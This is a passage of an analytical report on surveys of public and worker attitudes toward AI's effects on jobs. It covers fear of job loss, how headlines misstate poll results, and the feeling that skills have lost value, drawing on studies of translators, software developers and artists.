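The experiments suggest that a short text can move opinion in either direction, and that how soon it says change will come matters less than whether it is alarming. None followed people long enough to find out whether the effects last. The seven-point rise in Pew's figures may be due more to two years of repeated news and personal experience than to any single prediction, but no experiment has tested that.

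### Growth, pay and inequality

The Axios index that Berkowitz describes shows that Americans are less gloomy about AI's effect on economic growth than on jobs. But in Pew's 2024 survey, more of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on "the economy" over 20 years (31%) than a positive one (21%). Among the experts, 69% expected a positive effect. The public was probably more negative here than in the Axios index because "the economy" covers jobs and pay as well as output.

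The public's views on productivity are harder to reconcile with its views on jobs. If AI does work that people used to do, the remaining workers should produce more per person. Yet only 17% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make humans more productive, compared with 74% of experts. Another 45% of the public thought this was not too likely or not at all likely. Some respondents may have been thinking about whether AI makes people better at their work, rather than about output per worker. Someone who expects AI to make people lazy could expect both fewer jobs and less productive humans without contradiction.

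Many people expect the remaining jobs to be worse paid. In the Elon centre's survey, 68% of adults expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 59% agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared. Arntz and colleagues found that a majority of their respondents saw digital technology and automation as a cause of rising inequality. A person can consistently think that AI will make the country richer, employ fewer people and reward mainly its owners, but these figures come from separate surveys and do not show how many people hold all three views.

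### From "fewer jobs" to "afraid of unemployment"

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about it, and they can worry about the country without fearing for their own jobs. Headline writers sometimes miss these distinctions and treat the 71% who expect fewer jobs as people who fear unemployment.

Most Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs are at least somewhat concerned about job loss. In the 2024 Pew survey, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss, 30% were somewhat concerned, and only 13% were not too concerned or not at all concerned. Since 64% expected fewer jobs, at least three-quarters of that group must have been at least somewhat concerned. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs but only 25% were highly concerned about job loss, so at least a third of those who expected fewer jobs were not highly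 concerned.

People can also worry about AI taking jobs without expecting the total number of jobs to fall. In Napolitan's survey, 70% of voters were concerned that AI would take jobs from American workers, but only 42% thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, so at least 28% were concerned without expecting a net loss. That is reasonable, because a factory closure hurts its workers even if another factory opens elsewhere.

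Far fewer people fear for their own jobs than expect AI to reduce jobs overall. TechSpot (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 adults, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 30% feared that their own job might become obsolete. Arntz and colleagues similarly found that a majority saw a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

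Few people act on the expectation that AI will reduce jobs. In Battiston and colleagues' study, 66% of the control group expected AI to reduce employment, and nearly 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject. About 3% actually signed, and 52% of those signers chose the balanced petition over the pessimistic one. Signing took a few extra clicks on another website, so the 3% understates how many people care. Still, the share would probably be higher if two-thirds of the public were afraid of losing their livelihoods.

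## Fearing for one's own job

Job insecurity includes both how likely people think they are to lose their own job and how much the prospect worries them. Work psychologists call these cognitive and affective job insecurity. They often go together, but a translator two years from her pension may be almost certain that her agency will drop her and not mind much, while a colleague with a new mortgage may worry a lot about a 5% chance.

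In *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) quote Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in Virginia who uses AI regularly and believes it could soon replace him. Segal is already planning a business that would escort patients between medical appointments. He clearly thinks he is likely to lose his job, but the interview doesn't show how much that frightens him.

Psychological scales of AI anxiety are of limited use for measuring people's fear for their own jobs. Wang and Wang's widely used 21-item AI Anxiety Scale has a group of items on job replacement, but these are about AI taking people's jobs or making people dependent, not about the respondent's own job. A retired teacher could therefore score high on them. Single poll questions are cruder, but some are about the respondent's own job.

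### Gallup's two questions

In most years since 2017, Gallup has telephoned a random sample of Americans in August and asked those with jobs whether they are worried that technology will make their job obsolete "in the near future". This is Gallup's longest-running question on the subject, and it is one of six about things that could happen to them personally, such as a pay cut or a layoff.

Between 13% and 17% of U.S. workers worried about losing their jobs to technology in the four polls from 2017 to 2021, and 22% did in 2023 (Gallup, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the figure was 27% in August 2026, up from 20% a year earlier.

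Few people answer the question each time. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for the latest poll, of whom 507 had jobs. Differences between samples of that size could easily be due to chance unless they exceed five to six points. The rises from 15% to 22% and from 20% to 27% are slightly larger than that, but the dip between 2023 and 2025 is smaller. More workers worry about technology now than in 2021 or earlier, but the polls are too small to show whether worry climbed steadily after ChatGPT appeared or jumped twice.

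The 2023 rise was specific to technology. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that none of the other five worries had changed significantly since 2021. Almost all of the increase came from college graduates, as the share who were worried rose from 8% to 20%. Gallup suggests that people had mostly thought of computers as replacing warehouse and assembly-line work, and that ChatGPT added writing and coding. Graduates have become more worried since then. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the latest poll, puts the share who are worried at 29% for graduates and 25% for other workers, who were at 24% in 2023.

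The 2026 rise may partly reflect anxiety about jobs in general. Allwork.Space's *Job market anxiety rises as 42% of Americans worry* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve survey in which 42% of respondents said finding or keeping a job was a concern, up from 37% in 2024. Hiring slowed sharply in 2025. People who doubt they could find another job have more reason to worry about any threat to the one they have, even if the threat is no greater.

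Gallup's other question asks employees how likely technology is to eliminate their job within five years. O'Brien and Sanders report that 18% said "very" or "somewhat" likely in February 2026, up from 15% in 2025. Makridis gives roughly 19% for the same quarter. The share answering "very likely" has mostly stayed at 3% to 4%, so the increase seems to have come mainly from people answering "somewhat likely."

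Several things could explain why 27% of workers worry but only 18% think the loss is likely. People can reasonably worry about unlikely events, such as a house fire. The worry question also offers only "worried" and "not worried", so some mildly uneasy people will pick "worried". Finally, Gallup always asks about layoffs and cuts to pay, hours and benefits before it asks about technology, which may put people in a gloomy mood.

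"Obsolete" is also vaguer than "eliminated". In 2023, 22% worried their job would become obsolete and only 20% worried about a layoff, so some people must have feared obsolescence without fearing a layoff. They may have expected their employer to move them to other work, or been thinking of their skills going out of date.

The difference in time horizons should have the opposite effect, since more can go wrong in five years than in "the near future". If both questions covered the same period, the gap between the two results would probably be wider. But both results point in the same direction, and the panel survey is far larger, so chance affects its result much less.

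### The Reuters/Ipsos headline

In June 2026, several news sites reported that half of Americans feared losing work to AI. The figure came from Ipsos (2026), which asked 4,531 adults for the news agency Reuters how concerned they were about various possibilities, including that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work". Twenty-seven percent were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. Ipsos gives the total as 53% because it added the figures before rounding them. Another 22% were not very concerned, 15% not at all concerned, and the rest were unsure or skipped the question.

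The Reuters headline, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026), mentions the household but replaces "somewhat concerned" with "fear". Other outlets left the household out of their titles. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) describes the question correctly in its first sentence but not in its title. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They’ll Lose Their Jobs To AI* has the most misleading title, because the poll did not ask people separately about their own jobs.

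Asking about a household rather than one worker can make a large difference. Suppose that 30% of workers are concerned about their own job, and that a couple who both work count as concerned if either of them is. If the partners' worries are independent, the share of concerned couples is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A poll could therefore show that half of households are concerned when fewer than a third of workers are. Real households vary, and some have no workers, but Ipsos also interviewed retired people, who could be thinking of a daughter who lives with them.

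Reuters also reported that 37% of respondents "did not worry about this at all", but that figure combines the 15% who chose "not at all concerned" with those who chose "not very concerned". Ipsos's own release is therefore a safer source than the news story.

In the same poll, 75% were concerned about the possibility that AI will eliminate jobs "in some professions". That concern is easy to share, because new technology nearly always eliminates some jobs somewhere.

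Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) found a much smaller number when it asked 1,309 employed people to predict what would happen to their own job. Asked which of five statements came closest to their view, 6% chose "AI will replace my job", 34% expected AI to improve their job, 24% expected it to make the job harder or less fulfilling, and 34% expected no effect. A worker who saw a 40% chance of replacement would probably have chosen one of the other four statements, so the 6% leaves out many worried people.

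The table lists these results and one from a Fox News poll that O'Brien and Sanders describe. In that poll, about seven in ten employed voters were not very or not at all concerned.

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | What counts towards the share | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June | Employed people | "AI will replace my job" is closest to their view | 6% |
| Gallup, February | Employees | They think it at least somewhat likely that technology will eliminate their job within five years | 18% |
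| Gallup, August | Employed people | They are worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 27% |
| Fox News, March | Employed voters | They are at least somewhat concerned that AI could eliminate their job | Up to about 30% |
| Ipsos for Reuters, June | All adults | They are at least somewhat concerned that AI will put them or someone in their household out of work | 53% |

The shares are higher when the questions are about worry rather than prediction, and about the household rather than the respondent. Only the first four polls are about people's own jobs.

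### Are workers too optimistic about themselves?

Psychologists have found that people tend to think they are less likely than others to suffer many kinds of harm, such as illness and car accidents. The gap between Pew Research Center's 71% for the country and Gallup's 18% for people's own jobs doesn't show that they think the same way about their jobs.

Suppose AI removes 20 of every 100 jobs over the next 20 years, and all 100 workers know exactly whose jobs will go. All 100 would correctly expect fewer jobs, but only 20 would expect to lose their own. That 80-point gap is wider than the 53 points between Pew's result and Gallup's, although nobody in the example is too optimistic.

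The gap can be even wider if nobody knows whose job will go. Each of the 100 workers then has a 20% chance of losing their job, so all of them should say that this is unlikely while still expecting fewer jobs overall.

The two polls also cover different periods. If the 20 jobs disappeared at a steady pace over 20 years, only about five would go in the first five years, the period Gallup asks about. The 18% of employees who think they are likely to lose their job would then be too pessimistic. Some of the 20 jobs might also disappear when people retire and nobody replaces them, without any worker losing a job.

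To test for optimism, researchers would need to ask the same workers to estimate both their own chance of losing their job and the average worker's chance over the same period. Individual risks differ, but across a representative sample they have to average out to the overall risk. If workers put their own risk at 10% on average and the typical worker's at 20%, they can't all be right. They might be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about everyone else, and only later job losses could show which.

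When a risk falls heavily on a minority, most workers are safer than average. In the example where 20 jobs are certain to go and 80 are certain to stay, 80 workers are. A survey finding that most workers consider themselves safer than average would therefore not be enough to show that they underestimate their own risk.

The Groundwork survey comes closer to a useful comparison, because it covered both people's line of work and their own job. Thirty-six percent said AI was having a positive impact on their line of work, 28% a negative one, and 34% none. For their own jobs, 34% expected an improvement, 30% expected AI to replace or worsen the job, and 34% expected no effect. So people did not see their own jobs as much safer than others' jobs in the same line of work. The comparison is loose, because one question was about the present and the other about the future, and the first was also put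 to people looking for work.

Workers may still be too optimistic about their whole occupation. An accountant might expect AI to replace translators but not accountants, while a translator expects the reverse. The Groundwork survey can't show whether this happens, because it had no question comparing people's own line of work with others.

### What the Gallup panel study found

One way to judge whether workers' fears are realistic is to see whether those most exposed to AI are also the most afraid. Makridis checked this using four rounds of Gallup's panel surveys between 2023 and early 2026. Some workers answered more than once, so Makridis could also see what else changed when a worker's fear changed.

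Makridis first compared people by how often they used AI at work. In most survey rounds, people who used it daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to call losing their job very likely as people who used it a few times a month or a few times a year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. But the fear is rare even among frequent users, who make up about three in ten employees, according to O'Brien and Sanders. If 3.5% of all workers call losing their job very likely, and frequent users are twice as likely as everyone else to say so, the share is about 5% among frequent users and just under 3% among the rest.

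Makridis suggests that frequent users start to feel expendable as they watch AI become part of their daily work, unless a manager shows them how it makes them more valuable. But comparing frequent and occasional users doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because the two groups also have different jobs. Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to already hold good jobs. The raw comparison would understate any effect of AI use on fear if workers in good jobs generally feel safer, but overstate it if good jobs involve more of the writing and analysis that AI does well.

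An index by Eloundou and colleagues estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a generative AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do at least as well as a person. Makridis matched each worker to their occupation's score and found that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their jobs. This difference began to widen in early 2026.

This suggests that workers' fears are partly realistic, since they follow an outside measure of what AI can do. It also gives another explanation for the fears of frequent users. A copywriter may use AI every day because it writes good copy, and fear it for the same reason, even if the daily use adds nothing to the fear. But exposure is an imperfect guide to the risk of losing a job. If a model can do half of an accountant's tasks, the firm might employ fewer accountants or take on more clients with the same staff.

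Workers whose employer has adopted AI are also more likely to fear losing their job. O'Brien and Sanders report that 23% of people whose organisation had adopted AI thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job. About four in ten workers said their organisation had adopted it, which implies a figure of about 15% for everyone else.

Finally, Makridis compared the same workers at different times. Workers scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on employee engagement when they said technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job than when they had no such concern. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If engagement scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move a worker from the middle of a group of 100 to about 42nd place, counting from the least engaged. When workers had this concern, their burnout was also 0.18 standard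 deviations higher, their job satisfaction was 0.19 lower, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

Comparing workers with themselves over time rules out explanations based on traits that don't change. In an ordinary survey, lifelong pessimists could make fear and low engagement go together, because they may both expect the worst and dislike work. Here, their answers affect the result only if their fear changes between rounds. The comparison also rules out the effect of the kind of job people do, as long as they stay in it. Makridis also says that the results about managers hold up after allowing for trends in each industry and occupation, so a bad year for journalism would not explain those results.

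Engagement at work may fall because of something else that changes at the same time as the fear. If a company loses its biggest customer, its staff may start to fear for their jobs and lose interest in their work, and AI may have little to do with either. Burnout could also cause the fear, by leading workers to think that a machine could do their job. And because people answer all the questions in one sitting, a bad week could make every answer more negative. Timing would help to separate these explanations, for example if fear regularly rose one survey round before engagement fell.

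The same doubts apply to Makridis's recommendations to employers. Employees who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were six to seven points less likely to report fear of losing their job. The link between frequent AI use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among people who gave the highest rating for respect, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt cared for. For people who rarely used AI, management made little difference.

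These differences are large next to the 19% of workers who think the loss is likely. They hold when Makridis follows the same workers over time, which is better evidence than a single survey. But news that a department may close will probably make its workers feel less respected as well as more afraid. Gallup also sells employers advice on engagement and management, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that good managers reduce fear. An experiment that trained the managers of randomly chosen teams would be a fairer test of that conclusion.

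### Fear and reported job losses

Fears about the next five years can't be checked yet, but workers can say whether they have already lost a job because of AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned YouGov to ask 1,250 employed Americans about this between 30 July and 4 August 2026. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Dixon reports that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data, and about 9% said they had received a promotion they connected with AI.

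Three percent over about three and a half years is a little under 1% of workers a year. For 18% of workers to lose their jobs within five years, the rate would have to be nearly 4% a year, more than four times as high. So far, workers' fears look too high for the recent pace of job losses. Hartley and colleagues found that the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, which looks higher still, though people often overstate small chances when a survey asks for a percentage.

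The comparison is unfair in one respect to people who fear for their jobs, because they are predicting the future of a technology that is improving quickly. Dixon points out that AI agents may automate more of a job than earlier tools did.

The survey also included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time. Even if every unemployed American had lost their job to AI, which is certainly false, the total would rise only from 3% to about 7% of the labour force. That calculation leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a summary of the Groundwork poll, adds that unemployed people were more likely to think AI was already harming their line of work. Dixon's sample may therefore have missed some of the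 people AI had hurt, but people out of work may also be gloomier about everything.

Workers often can't know whether they lost a job because of AI, since employers don't always give the real reason. In a Gallup report on laid-off workers that the trade news site HR Dive describes, AI was not among the specific reasons people gave. Many blamed restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, but Gallup points out that AI may have influenced those decisions without anyone telling the workers. Workers may also suspect AI when it wasn't the cause. Reuters interviewed Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer who had lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had played a part. She may be right, but a client short of money could have made the same decision.

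Careless answers can also distort a figure as small as 3%, which represents fewer than 40 people from an opt-in panel. In Mercer's test of opt-in respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. YouGov's members may be more careful, but if only one in a hundred clicked "yes" without reading the question, a third of the reported losses would be false. Careless answers would also inflate the reported numbers of new jobs and promotions.

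The workers most afraid of losing their jobs may also not be the ones most at risk. Makridis found that frequent AI users were the most afraid. But laid-off workers differed from employed ones in their use of AI, and Gallup concluded that people who don't use it are "more vulnerable in the job market", according to HR Dive. Both findings can be true if the fear is about the next few years and the layoffs reflect the last few. AI use may also have little to do with either fear or layoffs, and workers in secure, growing companies may just get more access to the tools.

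Gallup could check whether these fears come true, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. For workers who said in 2023 that they were very likely to lose their job within five years, that period ends in 2028. If Gallup keeps interviewing them after they leave their jobs, it can compare what happened to them with what happened to workers in similar jobs who were not afraid.

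## Feeling that one's skills have lost value

Workers experience skill devaluation when they are as good at their work as ever but feel that AI has made their skills earn less than they used to. This can happen even to those who keep their jobs until retirement, and it can affect esteem as well as pay.

People often confuse the feeling that one's skills have lost value with deskilling, which is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and with dependence, which is being unable to work without a tool. A surgeon who leaves most operations to a robot may lose a skill that is still scarce and well paid, while a translator may be as skilled as ever when the price of her work collapses.

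Surveys ask about losing skills or depending on AI more often than about skills losing value. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* (2026) reports that 42% of workers worried about becoming overly dependent on AI and 35% about losing critical skills. Neither figure measures whether workers feel their skills have lost value, and people who worry about losing a skill presumably think it still matters.

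### A translator and a chess player

Suppose an agency keeps a translator on but now sends her machine translations to correct, at half her old rate per word. She knows her languages as well as before, but whether her skill earns her less per hour depends on how fast she can correct. If she used to translate 300 words an hour at 12 cents a word, she earned $36 an hour. Correcting 600 words an hour at 6 cents a word would still earn her $36, but correcting 400 would earn her $24, a third less. A survey that recorded only the rate per word would show the same loss in both cases.

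Esteem can fall even when pay doesn't. She might earn her $36 and still notice that the agency now treats her as a proofreader. She also uses only part of her skill, because correcting a sentence takes knowledge of both languages but little of the ability to compose one. If she stops composing for long enough, her skill may decline as well as lose value.

She also blames AI, and she may be wrong. The agency might have cut its rates because it lost a client. A survey can record her belief, but only evidence about the agency's prices and costs could show whether it is correct.

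Economists are more interested in the economic value of skills than in how people feel about it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, demand for different kinds of expertise shifts quickly, wages shift with it, and the main problem is helping people move from old work to new. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value as machines become cheaper and more capable. The translator's skill could lose value in either scenario, but only in the first could she count on learning another skill that pays.

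AI can lower the price of a skill without matching its best practitioners. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reviews several studies in which generative AI helped inexperienced and low-performing workers most, on fairly concrete tasks such as coding and writing. If beginners can produce average work, average professionals face more competition. On complex, open-ended tasks the pattern can reverse. In a study of entrepreneurs who received AI advice, the highly skilled benefited while the businesses of low performers did worse, because the results depended on which advice they followed. The ability to judge which advice to follow may become more valuable.

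Chess is a harder test of the definition, because a machine can outclass people at a skill without making it worthless. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. People still play chess and admire its champions, because spectators want to see what a person can do. Most people who order a translated contract, by contrast, only want the contract. Machines could therefore lower the price of a skill mainly when buyers care about the result rather than who produced it. Even a chess player could find that nobody will pay for opening analysis that free software does better.

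Admiration from others doesn't always protect a player's sense of worth. Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

### Gans's argument about replaceable workers

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has modeled something close to Lee's complaint. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in July, Gans argues that a machine can make people's work less meaningful before it replaces them, and even if nobody ever uses it.

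The argument starts from the premise that workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A translator of medical leaflets may be glad that patients can read them and that her work made this possible.

The next premise is that workers judge this difference by comparing what they produce with what would have existed without them. *AI Takes the Meaning First* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that explains the model, calls the value of that alternative the perceived fallback. If the translator's leaflet is worth 100 to its readers and a mediocre colleague's would have been worth 60, her contribution is 40.

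Now she learns that a program could produce a leaflet worth 90. Her contribution shrinks to 10, although her leaflet is as good as before and the agency hasn't bought the program. It shrinks because of the program's salience, meaning how aware she is of the program and how much she believes in it.

Gans also assumes that meaning helps attract people to a job, and that employers can therefore pay less for work that people find meaningful. Experiments offer some support. Nikolova and colleagues note that people work harder, and in some cases accept less money, when they think a task matters.

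As an example with invented figures, suppose the translator's work is worth $200 a day to the agency, and she would want $180 a day for it if it had no meaning for her. If the difference she makes is worth $30 a day to her, she accepts $150 and the agency keeps $50. The agency then has no reason to choose a machine that would leave it with $40. But once she learns what the machine can do, the difference she makes is worth only $10 to her, so she wants $170 and the agency would keep only $30. The machine is now the better deal, even though it hasn't improved, because its existence raised the pay she wants.

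A developer can profit from this, because the agency would now pay up to $10 a day for a machine that it would previously have refused. But the agency and the developer together gain $40 a day from the machine, less than the $50 the agency gained from the translator before the machine existed. The $10 difference is lost even if the translator finds another job that suits her equally well. In Gans's model, an invention can therefore be profitable while lowering welfare. Developers may even have a reason to automate the more meaningful and lower-paid of two tasks, because the machine removes more meaning there.

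In an earlier version of the abstract, Gans called this loss a "meaning externality". An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. That version also described a developer who demonstrates a machine in public before selling licences, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative. In the model, better quality improves what the machine produces, while publicity alone only makes human work less appealing.

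The example assumes that the translator's pay rises to make up for the lost meaning. If an existing contract fixes her pay, she bears part of the loss herself. Suppose the contract pays her $165 a day, $15 more than she needed to stay. If the job then loses meaning that she values at $20 a day, she bears $15 of the loss, and the agency has to pay her another $5 a day or lose her.

### Objections to the argument

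Many workers could already be replaced by other people. A clerk in an office of 50 knows that a colleague could do the same work tomorrow, so a machine that could also do it barely changes how replaceable the clerk is. The model applies most strongly to people who thought that nobody else could do what they do, so it may describe surgeons and novelists better than it describes most employees.

Some people value using a skill for its own sake, regardless of the difference their work makes, as most amateur chess players do. Fortune quotes Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI every week for mundane tasks. Colleagues have told her it could also make her slides, but she makes them herself because "it took me time to hone up my skill".

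To feel that their skills have lost value, workers must also believe that AI can do their work well enough. CNBC (2026) reports a survey in which 55% of workers thought that AI would one day match them at some of their tasks or more, and 28% said it could replace at least a quarter of their responsibilities. Among people who used AI daily or weekly, 47% expected it to replace at least a quarter. The belief is common, but it is about the future, and for most workers it covers only a small part of the job.

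A more philosophical objection is that some of the lost meaning may have rested on a mistake. If the translator thought nobody could replace her and a truthful demonstration corrected her, it is debatable whether this harmed her. According to SmarterArticles, Gans acknowledges that the model counts meaning based on such a mistake as a real benefit. People usually want to know the truth about their work, but it can hurt them.

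The evidence so far suggests that any effect is small. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study, which Gans cites, of 20 European countries where robot use grew by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020. That growth, in robots that companies had actually installed, was associated with a drop of only 3.5% in how meaningful the average worker reported their work to be. Nikolova and colleagues also cite research in which people in occupations more exposed to AI were generally no less satisfied with their jobs, and a Finnish study that found no link between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction. If news of a capable machine took much meaning out of work, satisfaction should probably have fallen in the most exposed occupations.

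### Preferring work by humans

Skills may also keep their value because people prefer human work to identical work from a machine. Nikolova and colleagues tested this with representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All participants rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told a random half that a human professional had written the slogans and the rest that an AI system had.

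People who thought the slogans came from AI rated them lower in quality and had less trust in the author's ability to write an effective slogan. This agrees with earlier experiments on art and other creative work, though some were small, such as two in a paper on paintings that had 149 and 148 participants.

The same label also made participants less likely to offer a slogan of their own at the end. About a quarter did, but the share was 3.4 percentage points lower among those who had read "AI" slogans, a relative drop of 13% that came mostly from the Dutch sample. This group also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

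Although people put less effort into a task when a machine seemed able to do it, this doesn't clearly support Gans, because they also thought the machine did it worse. On Gans's account, a poor machine should make a person's own contribution look more valuable, so they should have offered more slogans. Perhaps participants felt that a campaign that used AI was not serious enough to deserve their help. In another experiment that Nikolova and colleagues cite, Abel and Johnson found that an AI label increased effort in a follow-up task, though that task involved reading and not inventing anything.

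Ratings are also weaker evidence than prices. A client may say that a human translation is better and still choose the machine's because it costs a tenth as much. A preference for human work can help sellers only if buyers know who did the work, and few people who read an instruction manual ask who translated it. Human authorship probably protects portrait painters and novelists, whose buyers care about the person, much more than it protects translators of manuals.

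### What software developers lose and gain

Researchers have looked closely at software developers' professional identity, the part of their self-image that rests on their occupation and its skills. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) describes how people revise this image when their work no longer matches it. It also summarises an earlier study of 11 engineers at one company, whose reactions to AI differed by seniority. Junior developers felt that AI threatened their ownership of the work, while senior developers felt that it threatened their control over code they were responsible for.

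For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. The company had introduced AI tools about a year earlier and now asked staff to place themselves on a five-level scale of AI use. The interviews averaged 50 minutes. The researchers labelled interview passages by theme, then counted how many people in each role had mentioned each theme.

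| Role | People interviewed | Disruption of craft identity | Loss of meaning or satisfaction | Distress about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Architects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Testers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One engineer had taken pride in using keyboard shortcuts well and finding his way around a large codebase, but said these skills were "not that important anymore". This is skill devaluation in the strict sense, because he still had the skills. Another said, "I'm a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". His complaint was mainly about authorship, because he had defined himself by writing the code. He also worried about losing his skills and started each day with some coding by hand. A third said the finished product no longer felt like something he had made.

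The engineers also described benefits. One had to connect an app to parts of Android and iOS that he didn't understand. He said AI had removed the stress of facing the task the next day, but he was now anxious about whether he could stand behind the result. An architect was delighted that he "suddenly had a developer" in his back pocket and could build prototypes himself, but he also complained that AI was taking away the fun parts of his work.

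The architect's gain is awkward for the engineers, because if he can get a prototype without asking a developer, he needs part of the developer's skill less. An engineer at the company remarked that the architects no longer had a developer saying no to them. A tool can therefore extend one person's abilities while devaluing another's, even if the company dismisses nobody.

The finding that AI disrupted the craft of all ten engineers is less conclusive than it looks. Alami and colleagues set out to study psychological costs, and their interview guide asked about concerns, so an engineer needed only one relevant remark to be counted. The participants volunteered after a call from the company's AI programme director, who knew who they were, which may have made some of them more cautious. Nineteen of the 21 had at least ten years' experience, so the study shows little about people who learned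 to program with AI. It is also puzzling that no testers were counted, because a test manager told the researchers that a tester is easier to fire than an architect and that she avoided risky experiments with AI for that reason. She seems to have been worried about the standing of her role, even if the researchers did not count this as disruption of her craft.

Low status may explain why checking a machine's work feels like a demotion. Melegati cites a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, in which one major drawback of a testing career was the perception that testers are second-class citizens. If developers now spend their days inspecting AI-written code, they are moving towards a job that many of them look down on. Translators who correct machine drafts are in a similar position.

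### How the daily work has changed

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) compared programming with and without AI more systematically in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Between June and September 2026, they asked programmers how much they agreed with 26 statements about their work, once for programming with AI and once without it. The analysis covers 48 people, including 33 software engineers.

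On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" was 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. Ratings were also lower with AI for control over the design of the code (3.38, down from 4.54) and talking through problems with colleagues (3.06, down from 4.00). Respondents reported that with AI they more often lost track of what a piece of code was supposed to do and switched more between tasks.

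Agreement with statements about producing code hardly changed with AI. For writing large blocks of original code from scratch, it was 3.44 without AI and 3.52 with it, and the figures for finding and fixing bugs were also close. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the Danish engineer who only prompts and reads. Some respondents may have counted code that they had asked AI to write, or the programmers in this survey may have delegated less than the engineer did.

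Experienced programmers reported bigger changes. Among the 34 with at least five years' experience, the average rating was 0.64 points lower with AI, compared with 0.10 points among the 14 with less. This was partly because the experienced group gave programming without AI a higher rating than the less experienced group did. People who spent years getting good at the old way of working have more to lose, but they may also remember it fondly.

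Mali and colleagues excluded nine people who had never programmed with AI from their main analysis. These nine expected AI to lower their rating for writing original code by 1.67 points, while people who used AI reported almost no change. Perhaps people expect working with AI to be worse than it is, which would fit Gans's emphasis on what people believe about a machine. But people who expect to hate it are also less likely to try it, and nine people are too few to show which explanation is right.

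The survey has other limits. The researchers recruited through a university mailing list and online communities, and respondents had to remember what programming without AI was like. None of the 26 statements was about whether programming skill had lost value, so the results show what might make a developer feel devalued, such as losing control over the design, but not whether developers feel that way.

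Some of the developers' skills may have become more valuable. For *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) interviewed 12 professional developers about how they make progress on complex tasks, and discussed the results with eight people in further interviews. They argue that the craft has changed, and that writing code no longer automatically brings an understanding of it. In an earlier laboratory study they cite, all 12 participants who tried to repair AI-generated code found it harder than repairing their own, and three never finished the task. If this is still true of current tools, the ability to understand a system well enough to repair it becomes scarcer as code becomes easier to produce.

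In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers mostly associated AI with efficiency and a lighter workload, but nearly half disagreed that it made their work more fulfilling. One explanation in the paper is that the tools take over some of the work developers enjoy, such as hands-on coding. AI can also make old skills more usable. A respondent in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), who was on disability after a career of more than 25 years, said that agents "let me code again".

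### Writers and illustrators

Studies of creative workers deal more with credit, and with which parts of a picture or story an artist can still claim. *Where Does the Human End* (2026) follows a group of Chinese digital painters over five years. As tools and norms change, the painters repeatedly revise what they delegate to AI and what they claim as their own. A one-time survey would miss this, because a painter who feels that AI has taken the value out of her work may, a year later, claim a different part of it as her own.

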